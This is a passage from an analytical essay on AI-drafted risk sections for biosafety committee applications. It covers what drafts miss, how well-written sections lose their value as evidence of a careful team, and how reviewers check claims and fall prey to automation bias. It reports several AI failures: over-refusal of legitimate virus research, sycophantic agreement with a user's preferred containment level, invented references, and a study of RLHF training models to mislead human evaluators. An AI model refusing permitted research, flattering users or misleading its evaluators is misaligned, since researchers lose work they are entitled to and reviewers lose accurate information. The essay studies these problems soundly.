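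Biosafety could use a test like *SAFARI* (2026), which compares the output of several leading models with hazard analyses from real projects in the car industry. Testers could give a model the plan from an approved protocol, without its risk section, and have experts compare the hazards and containment level the model identifies with those in the original. The experts should not know which version the model wrote. They would also need to assess the experiment themselves first, because the approved risk section may be wrong too.

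### What AI drafts do well

An AI draft doesn't have to be very good to improve on some human ones, such as Jones's five sentences or the sparsest of the Swiss animal applications. If a PI tells an AI system to answer every question on a form, the system will normally write something for each, and it can name many possible hazards in seconds. *AI in chemical risk assessment SWOT analysis report* (2026), a paper for the UK's Committee on Toxicity, lists speed and the ability to handle large datasets among AI's strengths.

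AI systems can also draw on literature that a busy principal investigator would not think to search. In the Ellen Roche case, a language model might have mentioned the danger that the investigators missed, or it might have relied on the same misleading study that reassured them.

Models have matched or beaten specialists on tests of laboratory knowledge for some time. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% at detecting errors in biological protocols, and human experts scored 38.4%. On a separate set of troubleshooting questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9% and the experts 79.0%. According to OODA Loop's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, models outperformed virologists with PhDs at solving practical laboratory problems. Hosseini and colleagues, who want people to keep control of risk assessment, accept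 that AI can sometimes troubleshoot work with microorganisms better than experienced microbiologists. Newer models are likely to do better.

These results are evidence that AI systems have enough knowledge of biology to write about its hazards. A model that can identify the step that will ruin an experiment can probably also identify some of the steps that will spill a virus.

### Why knowledge of biology is not enough

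A troubleshooting question describes the procedure and what went wrong, and it usually contains the facts the model needs to find the cause. But the author of a risk section has to decide which facts matter, and many of them concern a particular room, its equipment and the people who work there.

For protocol 23-02, an AI system could explain from general knowledge that a lentiviral vector inserts its genes into a cell's DNA and that a needle-stick could deliver it into a worker. But general knowledge doesn't include whether the student giving the injections has handled mice before, whether the safety cabinet has room for the cages, or whether people have to carry used needles across the room to reach the sharps bin. Hosseini and colleagues similarly argue, without having tested the claim, that AI cannot comprehensively assess the procedures, staff expertise, facilities or safety equipment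 for biosafety applications, and that a plan suitable for one institution may be completely inappropriate for another.

Jones could partly solve this problem by telling the system about the room. Given details about the student and the sharps bin, the system might use them better than a PI finishing the form late at night. It could also interview Jones before drafting anything.

But people don't always know in advance which facts are relevant. While picturing an accident with the needle, a PI may remember that the bench is crowded. If the PI instead gives the grant proposal to an AI system and reads its draft, they may never think about the bench, because the draft doesn't mention it and seems complete. Giving the system a view of the room would help only in part, since the models in LABSHIELD could see the bench and still missed many of the hazards on it.

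### Four kinds of error

Mistakes in an AI-drafted risk section can be sorted into false statements, wrong classifications, generic safeguards and omitted hazards. The evidence varies widely between these categories, and almost none of it comes from biosafety applications.

A false statement might be a claim that HEK293 cells come from mice, or a citation of a paper that doesn't exist. Harter's account confirms that invented references reach review boards, but better design can prevent many of them. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 produced a hazard analysis with 156 safety requirements, under a rule to cite nothing rather than invent a source. It gave a verifiable reference for 118 requirements and none for the other 38. Such a rule removes only the crudest false statements, because a real reference can still fail to support the sentence that cites it.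 False statements are probably becoming less common, at least in systems that look up their sources, and reviewers can check for many of them.

A draft may put a hazard or an experiment in the wrong category, for example by proposing level 1 for Jones's vector. Hosseini and colleagues warn that AI could misjudge how virulent or toxic an agent is. A system should usually get the risk group right, because it can look it up in a published list. The containment level requires more judgment, and tests in other fields suggest that models tend to underestimate risks. They underestimated severe hazards in LABSHIELD, and in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models consistently rated cybersecurity scenarios as less risky than senior professionals did.

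The PI's wording could make the risk section less accurate. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) lists sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, among the characteristic failures of language models. If Jones asks for a risk section for "a routine level 2 study", the system may simply justify level 2, whether or not its stated reasons produced that answer.

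Models can also be too cautious about biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports that models judged biological risk largely by surface wording and refused legitimate research more often than disguised threats. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura had this problem when Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to summarise about 200 grant abstracts, including some about viruses. A PI who works with dangerous pathogens may therefore get no draft, or may reword the request until the system accepts it, and the new wording could make the experiment sound safer than it is.

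The fault that readers of AI drafts report most consistently is generic safeguards, instructions such as "wear appropriate protective equipment" that would suit almost any laboratory. Ohio's staff and Cambridge's safety manager both complain of them, and the low marks for specificity in *HARNESS* are consistent with this. Generic safeguards may also be the easiest fault to reduce, since they come partly from prompts that contain no local detail. Human applicants write them too, and forms made up mostly of tick-boxes, like Jones's, encourage them.

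The best numerical evidence is on omitted hazards. GPT-5.2 missed about 30% of the unsafe factors in LABSHIELD. In the construction study, ChatGPT missed ten of the 30 types of hazard and the students missed nine, so omissions are common in human assessments as well. AI drafting may change which hazards are missed more than how many. If the construction result carries over to biology, a PI who only corrects what is in an AI draft will miss hazards that a careful check would find.

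## What does a well-written risk section prove once AI can write it?

Even if AI systems stopped making these mistakes and every AI-drafted risk section named the right hazards, committees would still lose the evidence about the team that a thorough risk section used to provide. Writing one took time and knowledge, and a careless team was less likely to put in the time or have the knowledge. A committee could reasonably take a good risk section as a hint that the same people would label the cages and report a spill.

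Laura Stark, who studied the meetings of three institutional review boards, told Inside Higher Ed in 2012 that members treat written errors as signs of whether a researcher is trustworthy. An applicant's misuse of the word "principal" annoyed one member. Stark said members want to know that researchers won't give the wrong dose or leave too much to students. She left open whether spelling is a good way to judge that.

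Economists would call a well-written risk section a signal. In the theory Michael Spence introduced in 1973, a signal is informative if it is easier to produce for people who have the quality in question than for people who lack it. A team that already knows its hazards only has to write them down, while a careless team must first find out what they are. If an AI system makes a thorough section easy for both to produce, the section no longer distinguishes the careful team from the careless one.

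### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 70% of teams are careful, and that 80% of careful teams and 30% of careless ones write a thorough risk section. AI drafting then raises those rates to 95% and 90%. Out of 1,000 teams, 700 are careful and 300 careless, and their applications divide like this:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough sections from careful teams | 560 | 665 |
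| Thorough sections from careless teams | 90 | 270 |
| Chance that a thorough section comes from a careful team | 86% | 71% |
| Thin sections from careful teams | 140 | 35 |
| Thin sections from careless teams | 210 | 30 |
| Chance that a thin section comes from a careful team | 40% | 54% |

Before AI, 560 of the 650 thorough sections come from careful teams, or about 86%. With AI, 665 of 935 do, or about 71%, which is close to the 70% the committee could have assumed without reading any of the sections.

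How strongly a thorough risk section indicates a careful team depends on how much more likely careful teams are than careless ones to write one. Before AI, they were 2.7 times as likely (80% against 30%). With AI, they are only 1.06 times as likely (95% against 90%). If both kinds of team were equally likely to write a thorough section, it would provide no evidence about which kind wrote it.

Committees also lose a way to decide which applications to examine closely. A committee that gave extra attention to teams with thin risk sections would have examined 350 applications before AI, including those from 210 of the 300 careless teams. With AI, it would examine 65 applications, including those from only 30 careless teams. For a committee with an hour per meeting, this may be the more serious loss.

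The documents still improve, because the number of thorough sections rises from 650 to 935 and a good list of hazards is useful whoever wrote it. The example also assumes that AI helps careless teams much more than careful ones. If AI raised the rate of thorough sections to 95% among careful teams but only to 35% among careless ones, 86% of thorough sections would still come from careful teams. Nobody has measured these rates for biosafety applications, so the best available evidence comes from other kinds of writing.

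### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for small tasks. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal, much like a cover letter. They used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job, and the site's records to estimate how long the applicant had spent on it.

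Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better, and those who did were more likely, once hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. In that period, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the tailoring score raised an applicant's chance of being hired as much as asking for $25.67 less. In applications from late March 2024 onward, the same improvement was equivalent to asking for only $14.85 less.

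Employers seem to have been right to lose interest. Proposals written with the website's own AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. But among the AI-written proposals, those with higher scores tended to have taken less time to write. The score no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job well. The time spent still did, but employers couldn't see it.

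The proposals still differed from one another, and their scores varied more than before. A committee may likewise continue to see strong and weak risk sections and believe that it can tell the teams apart.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carried no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

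These figures should not be applied directly to biosafety. Before ChatGPT, the average applicant spent about a minute and a half on a proposal, and the employer used it only to judge the applicant. A risk section takes more work, and the committee needs the information in it. Employers also choose one applicant from many, while an IBC can approve every team that applies. The signal failed because the quality of the text stopped depending on the effort behind it, and that probably does carry over to biosafety.

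Two other studies found that AI helps weaker applicants most, as the worked example assumes. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the introduction of the AI tool on the same website and found that people who had written poorly before improved more. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found the largest gains among weaker applicants, but mostly in standardised parts of the cover letter that had little influence on recruiters. The equivalent in a biosafety form might be the paragraph about gloves and lab coats. If so, details about a particular room and its staff would remain better evidence of a careful team, at least until PIs routinely give those details to an AI system.

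### When the signal survives

AI can weaken or strengthen writing as a signal of the writer's expertise. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) model the quality of a pitch as the sum of the writer's effort and expertise, the boost from AI, and chance. If experts and non-experts gain about equally from AI, readers find it harder to tell them apart. If experts gain much more, the pitch becomes a better guide to expertise than before.

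Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having 343 people write job applications or business pitches. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Then 801 evaluators with experience in the relevant field estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

ChatGPT made the evaluators 4–9% less accurate, depending on the measure, although on the simplest measure of error the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Evaluators knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, but this did not make up for the lost information. They were also willing to pay slightly more for an outside check, $39 on average compared with $37. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately.

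The overall loss was much smaller than in the worked example, perhaps because writers in 2023 still had to supply a lot themselves. For biosafety proposals, the loss could be larger or smaller. A careful PI can give an AI system better notes about the laboratory, which would preserve some of the difference between teams. But newer systems need less help to produce something that looks thorough, which favours careless PIs.

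### Manuscripts and grant proposals

The change is sharper in research papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues used word patterns in abstracts to identify preprints (papers posted before peer review) that an AI system had probably helped to write. They measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its words and sentences, and checked whether a journal or conference had published each paper by June 2024.

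More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

This evidence gives some reason to be suspicious of sophisticated prose in an AI-assisted paper. But complexity is different from thoroughness, and a risk section can be thorough without complex prose. Kusumegi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method almost certainly misses authors who edit AI text heavily. The papers it identifies may therefore come disproportionately from people who put in less effort, which could explain part of the reversal.

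Grant review is closer to what an IBC does, because grant reviewers also judge a plan. Qian and colleagues, whose estimates of AI use in grant abstracts appear in the previous section, also knew which of the two universities' confidential proposals had won funding. When they compared proposals by the same investigator, those with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded at NIH than those with low use. They found no clear difference at NSF.

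Because Qian and colleagues compared investigators with themselves, better scientists using more AI can't explain the NIH result. Investigators might still have used it more on their better projects. If the AI text itself contributed to the result, NIH's reviewers were giving credit for polish that had become easy to produce. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an essay on research funding, predicts this outcome and says applicants will respond by competing ever harder on surface quality.

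Employers on Freelancer.com began to discount polished proposals soon after ChatGPT appeared. These employers quickly learn whether a worker has finished the job, but an IBC member may never learn whether an applicant with an impressive risk section ran a careful laboratory, so committees may adjust more slowly. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite widespread use of AI. In the worked example, a committee that didn't adjust would expect 14% of the teams with thorough sections to be careless, but 29% would be.

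### Was good writing a fair test?

One reply is that committees should be glad to lose this signal, because it penalised people for their English. Kusumegi and colleagues provide some support. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43–89% more preprints (depending on the archive) after they began using AI, compared with 24–46% more for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to native language, but the gap suggests that the difficulty of writing in English had been holding some scientists back. An IRB member who judges character by typing errors would have been unfair to many of the same people.

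This is a good argument against judging teams by their fluency, but a weaker one against judging them by thoroughness, since a list of hazards in clumsy English can still be complete. AI drafting improves both, so the committee loses thoroughness as a useful signal as well as fluency, which was an unfair one.

Committees also have other evidence about a team, including its track record, laboratory inspections and the PI's answers to questions. In *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, Morton (2021) observed eight English research ethics committee meetings, which researchers can normally attend, and interviewed 12 reviewers. Judgements about whether to trust the researcher came up 19 times.

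These substitutes may not be as good. Employers on Freelancer.com responded to ChatGPT by relying more on reputation. Before ChatGPT, a one-standard-deviation improvement in an applicant's reputation score was worth as much to employers as a price cut of about $28. Afterward, it was worth $46. Yet Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that journal editors may similarly fall back on authors' pedigree and institution.

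An IBC may have better records than star ratings, such as training files and reports of past spills. But a committee that relied on track record would be least able to judge new PIs, who have almost none, including some of the scientists whom AI had helped with their English.

### What the investigator no longer learns

In the model that Cowgill and colleagues use, writers put in less effort as readers place less weight on what they write. For cover letters, this is partly a benefit because applicants save time. But the effort of writing a risk section also taught the team about the hazards.

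Hosseini and colleagues argue that applications to review committees are supposed to reflect a team's own planning and its understanding of the risks. They say that handing the writing to an AI system allows researchers to know less about the ethical side of their work. They did not measure this effect, and they list it among the questions that future policies should consider.

Protocol 23-02, the mock application to inject mice with a lentiviral vector, shows how the loss could matter. Its approved risk section could be excellent whether Dr Jones worked through the hazards or only signed an AI draft. Suppose the supplier runs out of self-retracting needles during the study. If Jones worked through the hazards, Jones knows the needles are there to prevent a needle-stick that could deliver the vector into a worker, and would probably pause the injections or ask the biosafety officer. If Jones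 only signed the draft, the shortage may look like a purchasing problem, and the laboratory may switch to ordinary needles.

More accurate AI systems would not solve this problem, and might make it worse by giving PIs less reason to check the draft. A committee can't fully solve it either. Reviewers can add a missing hazard to the form, but the people at the bench still have to know about it and remember it when something changes.

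How much learning is lost when AI writes the risk section depends on how much PIs learned from writing it before. Jones's original five sentences did not require much thought. Some PIs presumably copied last year's form or left it to a coordinator, who then did most of the learning.

AI drafting could also teach investigators more than writing alone would. For example, they can ask the system why it listed a hazard, and it may lead them to sources they would have missed. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI were 11.9% more likely to cite books and cited somewhat newer works, though they may not have read the books they cited.

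Whether a PI learns from an AI system probably depends on whether they think about the hazards before reading its draft. A PI who lists the hazards first and then compares the list with the draft has thought them through and may also find some they had missed. A PI who starts with the draft and corrects a few words may learn very little. Researchers could test this by questioning both groups about their projects' hazards a few months after approval. The application would be a poor test, because both PIs could submit the same text.

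## Which parts of a machine-written justification can reviewers check?

If polished writing no longer shows which teams are careful, a committee has to check the application's claims. A reviewer can look up some claims in minutes, but others require a laboratory visit or a specialist's judgment. If the draft leaves out a hazard, the reviewer has no claim about it to check.

### Four kinds of check on one application

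Suppose an AI system has drafted a longer risk section for protocol 23-02, Dr Jones's mock application to inject mice with a lentiviral vector.

Reviewers can check some claims using only a public source. If the draft says that a third-generation vector is unlikely to recombine into a working virus, a reviewer can quickly confirm this in Marshall University's guide to lentivirus containment (2016), but can't use the guide to confirm that Dr Jones's laboratory uses a third-generation system. According to Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2026), one laboratory's written procedure referred to third-generation vectors when the laboratory was using second-generation ones. The committee noticed the mismatch because it could compare the procedure with another document.

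The biosafety officer can visit the laboratory to check whether it owns sealed centrifuge rotors and self-retracting needles, and can check the training records on the same trip. But a visit before the work starts can't show whether staff will use the equipment.

Some claims need expert inference. Dr Jones says that CRISPR might have unintended effects, and the obvious worry is that a needle-stick could inject a worker with the vector. A specialist would have to judge whether the guide sequence for the mouse gene also matches the human one, how many cells the vector would reach, and what losing the gene would do to them. Published work helps with each question, but none of it describes this vector in this accident.

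A test can sometimes replace part of the inference. For a trial of modified immune cells, the minutes of Houston Methodist (2025) record that the sponsor tests the product for virus that can replicate before releasing it. That committee relied on the sponsor's account of the testing. Dr Jones's committee could not have even such an account before approval, because the laboratory has not yet made the vector.

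Finally, the draft may leave out a hazard. Dr Jones's form lists aerosols and contaminated sharps as the routes of exposure. It doesn't mention bites, although the staff will be injecting live mice and NIH's draft policy lists animal bites as an example of a route to assess. Every sentence on the form could be true despite this omission, so reviewers will find it only if they think of bites themselves.

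### How long a full check would take

The times in this table are assumed, not measured. They are for a reviewer who knows lentiviral vectors well and uses no AI tools, checking an AI-drafted section that has 12 claims with references. The reviewer takes two minutes to find each reference and ten more to see whether it supports the claim.

| Check | Example from protocol 23-02 | Assumed work | Time |
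|---|---|---|---|
| Public sources | Third-generation vectors rarely recombine | 12 references, 12 minutes each | 2 h 24 min |
| Laboratory visit | Sealed rotors and self-retracting needles | One visit, with travel and training records | 1 h |
| Expert inference | What the vector would do in a worker's cells | Three questions, 30 minutes each | 1 h 30 min |
| Missing hazards | Mouse bites | Writing a separate list and comparing it | 45 min |
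| Total | | | 5 h 39 min |

The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. A reviewer who only confirmed that the 12 papers exist would save two hours. The time estimates for checking the inference and looking for missing hazards are the least certain, because neither task has a clear end. After looking for hazards for 45 minutes, a reviewer still doesn't know whether they have missed any.

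### How much time committees have

Michigan State University's committee scheduled 90 minutes for its January 2026 meeting and reviewed five applications. That allows at most 18 minutes each, and the agenda had other items. The committee at Main Line Health (2026), a US hospital group, met for 35 minutes in March. It reviewed one renewal in full and discussed two stalled protocols with their investigator. NIH (2026) scheduled two hours for an April committee meeting in Frederick, Maryland, but even that would cover only about a third of the work in the table for a single application.

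However, meetings are only part of a review. Under UMass Dartmouth's *IBC Review Procedures*, the chair, the biosafety officer and an administrator screen each application first. Members receive the papers at least a week before the meeting, and one of them leads the discussion of each application. The chair and administrator limit the number of agenda items. Minutes don't normally record how long anyone spent reading.

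Giving all five of Michigan State's registrations the full check would have taken about 28 hours, or four hours for each of the seven members present. Some were plant studies at the lowest biosafety level and would have needed much less time. Four hours a month is possible but a lot to ask of people with other jobs, and not every member could do the specialist's share.

The minutes also give some idea of what committees catch in the time they have. Michigan State's committee approved one registration unchanged and four with edits. Many of its queries concerned inconsistencies and blanks, but it also told one investigator to address the probability and consequences of the hazards, and asked another to cover the possible release of genetically modified rice.

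At Main Line Health, the chair praised the renewal for its detail and thought some of the language came from grant applications. One member still noticed that the protocol listed the bleach strength as 1% in one place and 8% in another, when the standard is 10%. A physician pointed out that the protective equipment did not include surgical masks, so a splash could reach a worker's mouth. A veterinarian warned that cell lines can pick up pathogens from the serum used to grow them. The committee withheld approval until the investigator dealt with these points.

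A detailed, fluent application doesn't necessarily make reviewers less careful, and those with the right background do notice missing hazards. The number they miss is unknown, because minutes record only the hazards someone raised.

### Organisms with no single parent

Checking is hardest when the organism is new. For a familiar virus, a reviewer can start with its published risk group and past accidents at other laboratories. An organism assembled from several sources may have no risk group of its own and no history of accidents. A reviewer can learn little about how it will behave by visiting the laboratory, so most of the assessment has to rest on inference.

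NIH's draft policy sets out what this inference should cover. When the parent organism is not obvious, the risk assessment must include at least three levels of analysis:

1. **Source.** The investigator and the committee identify where each sequence came from and the risk group of that organism, if it has one. They must consider the highest risk group among the sources and the share of the genome that each contributed.
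2. **Function.** They assess what each sequence may do, including whether it could affect virulence or transmission.
3. **Combined effect.** They consider how likely the sequences are to do something together that none of them does alone.

A reviewer who has the sequences can largely check their sources against public databases. Checking their functions requires some judgment as well as published evidence, because a gene may behave differently in a new host. There may be no published evidence on the combined effect, since nobody has put those sequences together before.

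The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of parts. A construct with three sequences has three pairs, and one with ten has 45, not counting larger groups. An expert can dismiss most pairs immediately, but deciding which ones to dismiss takes judgment that a committee can't look up.

NIH's draft gives reviewers a useful starting assumption, that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. If an AI-drafted risk section says that an inserted gene will be inactive in the new organism, the proposer has to justify the exception, and the committee can ask for data. The assumption is less useful for judging combined effects, because it applies to each sequence separately. NIH acknowledges that a combination may be riskier than any of its sources, and suggests that this could justify stricter containment until further assessments are possible.

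An AI system can write confidently at all three levels, so its paragraph on combined effects may read as well as the one on sources, even though the evidence behind it is much weaker. Under the draft, many such organisms would also need NIH's approval, but NIH's experts would face the same lack of evidence.

### Invented references that passed expert review

No one has measured how many errors biosafety committees catch in AI-drafted applications. The largest body of evidence on expert readers comes from scientific publishing and concerns the easiest check, whether a cited paper exists.

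In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some titles were always untraceable because of ordinary errors, so the researchers counted only the increase after AI writing tools came into wide use. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained nearly 147,000 invented references in 2025. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references through to journal publication, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

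A second audit, published in *The Lancet*, found far fewer invented references but the same upward trend. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that about one biomedical paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit identified 4,046 invented references among 97 million, or about 0.004%, while Zhao and colleagues put the rate in the same archive at 0.27% by August 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in method. The *Lancet* team started from references that carried a database identifier, which an invented paper often lacks, and confirmed each case, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total. AI did not necessarily write every fake. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) points out that some may come from paper mills, businesses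 that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

Computer scientists also miss invented references, though they might be expected to know the problem best. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references that the detection company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report a higher rate, with at least two likely invented references in about one in twenty of that year's NeurIPS papers. Their definition includes real titles with substantially wrong authors, and they relied on software, whereas GPTZero's staff checked each case.

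The Association for Computational Linguistics reports that its reviewers identified many invented references and that it rejected the submissions containing them. But it still found invented references in more than 100 accepted papers during the final checks for its 2026 conference.

These failures probably happen because reviewers don't look up the references, rather than because they judge them poorly. Anyone can search for a title, but reviewers of a research paper read mainly for its methods and results. A biosafety committee with 18 minutes for an application is even less likely to look up its references. Software can do so cheaply, and one of Russinovich and colleagues' scans cost about four cents a paper. Checking whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it takes longer and is harder to automate. Zhao and colleagues consider real papers cited for claims they don't support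 more common than invented references, and harder to detect.

### Wrong arguments that persuade

When reviewers can't look up the answer, they have to judge the argument. Several experiments have tested how well people do this when an AI system is wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In one task, 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage. They accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it.

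The explanation for the increase is in doubt. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. When the critics fixed the problems in one version of the experiment and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, though they did not repeat the tests with people. The original study is therefore weak evidence that normal training makes models misleading. It is still fair evidence that hurried readers accept many wrong answers, since its readers accepted four in ten even before the training.

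*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an AI system, and then answered again. The system argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned to it. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-right system far more often than an always-wrong one (67% against 21%). Without that feedback, the always-wrong system persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

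Biosafety committees rarely get feedback of this kind, since an experiment can end without an accident even if its risk section was wrong. A good record could also mislead them. In the first experiment, a system that had been right four times then argued for a wrong answer, and it persuaded participants in 96% of cases. There were only 24 such cases, and they involved the questions participants had felt least sure about.

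The participants in that experiment were undergraduates, and experts should do better in their own field. Jones and colleagues found that true arguments had an advantage over false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Conversations were also much more persuasive than short written hints, so a written risk section may have less influence than a chatbot.

A written explanation can still make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

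| What participants saw | Answers judged correct | Accepted answers that were wrong | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Answer with arguments for it | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Answer with arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations increase false trust, but the bare answer did worst on their own measure (third column). The groups were small, so the differences between conditions may be partly due to chance. People did best when they also saw the case against the answer. This result is the most relevant to committees because a risk section normally argues only for the containment level that the proposer wants.

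Explanations seem to help most when readers can check the reasoning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, where each question contains everything needed to answer it. AI explanations raised their accuracy from 48.5% with the AI's answer alone to 72.5%, but they still corrected only 47.5% of its wrong answers. A biosafety reviewer can check less, because many of the facts that would expose a bad argument are in the laboratory.

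Doctors who edit AI-written notes usually know the patient. *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited it removed the false statement, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. These readers could compare the draft with what had happened, but a biosafety committee has to rely on the PI to do that.

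Even doctors find omissions harder to catch than other errors. *For the record* attributes this to the need to notice that something is missing, whereas other errors only require correcting something that is there.

### Are human justifications any easier to check?

One objection is that all of this also applies to applications written by people. A committee could never check from a form what happens in the laboratory, and human authors also leave things out. In the emergency department study, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions. When doctors wrote notes on the same cases without AI, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item, perhaps because it was not important. According to CIDRAP's report, earlier reviews found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. Most of those errors were presumably in references to real papers, but their number suggests that reviewers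 weren't checking references before AI either.

Committees themselves sometimes encourage generic safety text. The minutes of University of New England (2025) contain a template paragraph on centrifuging lentiviral material, with a blank for the disinfectant. Standard wording can help reviewers, because those who know the paragraph can go straight to what the proposer filled in.

The objection is therefore mostly right about any single claim, because a sentence about how a vector will behave is equally hard to verify whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI drafting does change how much text reviewers receive, what clues the text gives them, and who can answer for it.

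The amount matters because writing has become much faster and checking by hand has not. Under the time estimate's assumptions, ten more cited claims would take the proposer almost no time to add and the reviewer two hours to check. Applications may also become more frequent as well as longer. Zhao and colleagues found that the output of researchers whose biology preprints contained invented references roughly doubled, relative to that of comparable researchers, from the years before 2023 to 2025. It is not known whether biosafety applications have followed the same pattern.

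When a person writes a justification, a vague sentence or an empty box on the form can be a clue that they are unsure. AI systems tend to write as smoothly about what they have guessed as about what they know. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the system was about as persuasive when it argued for false answers on the final question (82%) as for true ones (76%), a difference that could be due to chance. That system was instructed to persuade, so a normal drafting tool might give reviewers more clues, particularly if the PI tells it to mark its guesses.

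Having no author who can explain a sentence is only partly a new problem, since PIs have long copied text from old forms and grant proposals. But a person usually wrote the copied text and had a reason for it. A PI can ask an AI system to explain a sentence it drafted, but the answer may be a new argument for the sentence rather than the reason it was included. In the Main Line Health example, an investigator who wrote both bleach strengths can probably say which one is the mistake. If an AI system had supplied them, both might differ from what the laboratory uses, and the investigator would have to ask whoever mixes the bleach.

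## Does automation bias affect a committee reading an AI-drafted proposal?

People tend to check less once a machine has given them an answer. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which someone does the wrong thing by following the machine's output.

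Both omission and commission errors could happen with Dr Jones's protocol 23-02. Suppose an AI system drafts the risk section and leaves out mouse bites. The committee makes an omission error if it would have thought of bites when starting from a blank page, but misses them because the list looks complete. If the draft proposes level 1 for the lentiviral vector and the committee agrees despite NIH's guidance, the committee makes a commission error.

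### The flight-simulator experiments

The research began in aviation, where engineers had added automation to reduce pilots' mistakes. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier asked whether it also caused new ones. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. About half of them had a computer aid that announced these events. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

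The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that students could have caught by glancing at the instruments, but they followed an average of 3.92 of them.

The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust in the aid doesn't explain this result. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors.

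Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for those without it, because they were more accurate on the events the aid handled properly. AI drafting could similarly improve most risk sections while making committees worse at noticing what the drafts leave out.

### Crews and accountability

In principle, each additional committee member is another chance to notice a missing hazard. Skitka tested this idea with 144 students, of whom 48 flew alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot also had to watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems.

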